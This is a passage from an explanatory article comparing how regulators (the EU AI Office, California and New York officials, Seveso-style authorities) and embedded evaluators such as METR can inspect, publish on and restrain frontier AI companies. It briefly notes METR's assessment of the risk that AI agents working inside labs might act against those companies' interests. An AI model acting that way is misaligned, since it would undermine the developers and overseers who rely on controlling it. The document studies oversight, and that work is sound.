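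Under the policy, the declaration means that Anthropic must now get an outside review of any Risk Report that covers such a model and has significant redactions. It does not oblige the company to stop. On 30 November, however, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up. Version 3.1 had specified that the company was free to pause even when the policy did not require it. Anthropic has therefore held back models after dropping its promise to do so, but it can end the pause whenever it chooses.

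### What public authorities can do

In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, whatever their own frameworks contain. Under the Code of Practice, each company defines its own risk tiers and must justify them, but the AI Office receives the framework and can disagree.

The Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access through the company's programming interface or to the source code. It can then request that a company comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

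These powers are the closest AI equivalent to those of a Seveso authority, but the AI Office does not have to approve a framework or a Model Report before the company releases the model. It also has no duty to inspect each company every year, so it may look closely at one only after something raises suspicion. Companies with models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

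California's officials have fewer powers. Only the Attorney General can sue a large developer for failing to publish or follow its framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A watchdog group can only complain. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use. Neither office can order a company to withdraw a model under this law.

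The company's own framework is also the main standard in such a case. The state can sue a company that releases a dangerous model it promised to withhold, but has much weaker grounds if the company first deletes the promise and publishes the new version with its reasons within 30 days. New York's law has a similar design, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

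Companies have also begun writing separate documents for legal compliance. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices match California's law and the European Code. OpenAI described its older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation for its practices, including internal ones that go beyond the legal requirements. Anthropic likewise addresses the law in a Frontier Compliance Framework and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. This could leave a company's most ambitious promises in the document that is harder to enforce. A court would have to decide whether California's duty to follow "its framework" covers both documents.

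### What the outside evaluators can do

Private evaluators now see more of what happens inside these companies than any American regulator does. In its first pilot, METR assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against those companies' interests. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it names.

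Anthropic's first Risk Report put the risk from automated research at very low. In May 2026, METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to change the public report along the lines the two had discussed. METR had no legal power to require this, so Anthropic could have left the report as it was. An Irish operator in the same position would have had one month to supply the missing evidence.

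The redactions are a bigger problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. That is a fair safety concern, but withholding the details also helps Anthropic against its competitors. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and describe the ones that mattered, but readers still have to trust its reading of evidence that, by its own account, had several plausible interpretations.

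Anthropic went further in October 2026, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to that of its employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had described the plan, with evaluators checking safety practices, reporting incidents and tracking figures such as the share of research that AI carries out.

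OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

| Who checks | What they can see | What they can publish | What they can stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
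| Seveso authority | The full safety report and the site itself | The report on request, without confidential parts | Use of all or part of the site |
| EU AI Office | Frameworks, Model Reports, further documents and the model | Little, because it must protect trade secrets | It can request a restriction or recall, and fine a company that refuses |
| California officials | Published documents, incident reports and summaries of internal risk | Anonymous yearly summaries of incidents | Nothing directly, though the Attorney General can sue |
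| METR at Anthropic | Much of what employees see | Its own reports, with narrow redactions | Nothing |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Whatever falls within the agreed scope | Their own reports, after possible redactions and delays | Nothing |

The comparison with bank examiners holds only partly, because examiners work for a regulator that can order the bank to change its practices. METR's staff can write that a threshold is too lax or that Anthropic has crossed it, but the company decides what to do. Under its policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on a Risk Report and propose policy changes for the board to approve. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to oversee the company's mission. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to order an outside review of a Risk Report, but according to Mowshowitz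 it had not done so for the August one.

Anthropic's chief executive seems to accept that this is not enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators at every frontier company, and would limit how fast companies may let AI improve itself. Such a law could stop a company from removing the evaluators or narrowing what they see. Whether it also stopped the company from rewriting the thresholds would depend on who had to approve a new version.
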